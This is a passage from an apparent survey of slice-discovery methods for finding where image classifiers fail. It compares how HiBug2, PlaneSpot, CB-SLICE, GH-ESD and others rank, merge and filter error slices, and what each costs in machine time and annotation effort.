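Most people will read only the top of a long list, so the order matters. HiBug2 puts the slices with the lowest accuracy first. Suppose one slice has 10 images, 8 of them misclassified, and another has 200 images, 100 of them misclassified. HiBug2 ranks the smaller slice higher, although it contains far fewer errors and its low accuracy is more likely to be due to chance. PlaneSpot ranks slices by error rate times number of errors, which gives the small slice 6.4 and the large one 50. Applying that rule to HiBug2's slices would take almost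 no extra work, since the error rates and counts are already available.

Konforti and colleagues propose a different score for CB-SLICE, which takes into account whether a slice makes sense as a group:

$$SI=\left(1-e^{-N/\tau}\right)\cdot\frac{1}{2}\left(MC+\frac{1+SC}{2}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the effective size of the slice, and τ controls how heavily the score penalises small slices. $MC$ is 1 if the classifier gives every image in the slice the same wrong label, and 0 if the wrong labels are spread evenly over the classes. $SC$ is the average cosine similarity between the images and the centre of the slice. With τ = 10, a slice of 20 images with $MC=1$ and $SC=0.8$ scores 0.82, while a slice of 5 images with the same $MC$ and $SC$ scores 0.37.

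With only two classes, every misclassified landbird gets the same wrong label, so $MC$ measures little more than whether the slice mixes landbirds with waterbirds. However many classes there are, the score is higher for more coherent slices, and coherence did not help the students recognise a correct hypothesis. CB-SLICE's slices contain only errors, so a high score cannot show that the classifier does badly on everything that fits the description. Konforti and colleagues did not test whether this ranking helps people find real failures sooner.

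### Merging repeats

Ranking the slices well does not help much if the first twenty describe the same failure. In the face-recognition test by Gannamaneni and colleagues, the top five slices were all people in hats, so a reviewer starting at the top would read five entries about the same failure.

Chen and colleagues' repair test also suggests that slices are not separate bugs. Fine-tuning on white, sitting teddy bears raised accuracy from 0.840 to 0.862 on slices that shared only one of those tags. Anyone who counted those slices as independent problems would have overestimated how many repairs were needed.

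The gain was small, though, compared with the rise on the repaired slice, and it came from a single experiment with one slice. If all the white-bear slices had one cause, the repair should have helped them more, although the overlapping images were already fairly easy for the model, which left less room to improve. A shared tag is therefore a weak reason to merge two slices. A better reason would be that they contain mostly the same misclassified images. HiBug2 already has the data to calculate this overlap, but Chen and colleagues do not report how many slices would remain after merging.

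Yan and colleagues provide a rare count of slices before and after such a clean-up. They ran ConceptSlicer, which tags images with objects that a segmentation model recognises, on their car detector and got nine slices. After they removed the inconsistent ones and merged those that overlapped heavily, three remained, involving airplanes, buses and motorcycles. Keeping the same proportion of HiBug2's 1,086 slices would leave 362, which would still take six hours to read. Nine slices are a tiny sample, and people had to look at all of them to do the clean-up.

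### Discarding false alarms

No study here timed how long people take to discard false alarms, but the experiment with students does give a false-alarm rate. Among the hypotheses the researchers could check, 27% of those based on Domino's slices and 51% of those based on PlaneSpot's fell short of the 20-point threshold. These errors had already passed a person's inspection, so only a further check on new images could remove them.

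HiBug2 has no equivalent figure because nobody has given people its slices and counted how many led to correct conclusions. Its tags remove the uncertainty about what a slice contains, but a slice of ten images can still have low accuracy by chance, and a list of 1,086 slices offers many opportunities for that.

Zhang and colleagues try to automate this step. GH-ESD keeps a hypothesis only if errors become more common as images fit it better. On their benchmark, GH-ESD returned 102 slices and HiBug2 returned 3,666. At one minute per slice, a person would need 1.7 hours to read the first list and 61 hours to read the second. The descriptions in the shorter list still matched more of the failures that experts had identified. The statistical check probably explains only part of the difference, since GH-ESD also writes whole hypotheses instead of enumerating combinations of tags. Zhang and colleagues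 did not measure how many of the 102 slices a person would reject.

### Machine time and the price of a test

HiBug2 takes far less time to produce its list of results than a person takes to read it. Tagging images takes up over 95% of the running time, with one query of about six seconds for each image. For 10,000 images, that would take almost 17 hours one query at a time, but Chen and colleagues report a total of about 30 minutes with 50 queries running in parallel. The tags can be reused, so testing a repaired classifier takes only a few more seconds once its predictions are available.

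LADDER is also cheap, in its case because its language model processes a few hundred retrieved sentences and no images. Ghosh and colleagues put the total cost of using the language model at about $28, excluding captioning the photographs and computing the embeddings.

Clustering needs no language model, but explaining the clusters can take many queries. VISLIX runs up to ten rounds of questions and answers between two models on each error before it summarises a group. The person detector made 2,874 errors, so explaining them could take up to 28,740 exchanges.

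All of this review takes little time compared with testing whether a method works. To build GESD, annotators spent 1,500 person-hours matching errors to the 42 failure hypotheses and correcting the outlines of objects. That is about 36 hours per hypothesis, on top of the time three senior researchers spent writing the definitions. Debugging a detector doesn't require this annotation, which provides trustworthy ground truth for evaluating methods. Zhang and colleagues have published the dataset, so other teams can test their methods on it without repeating the work.
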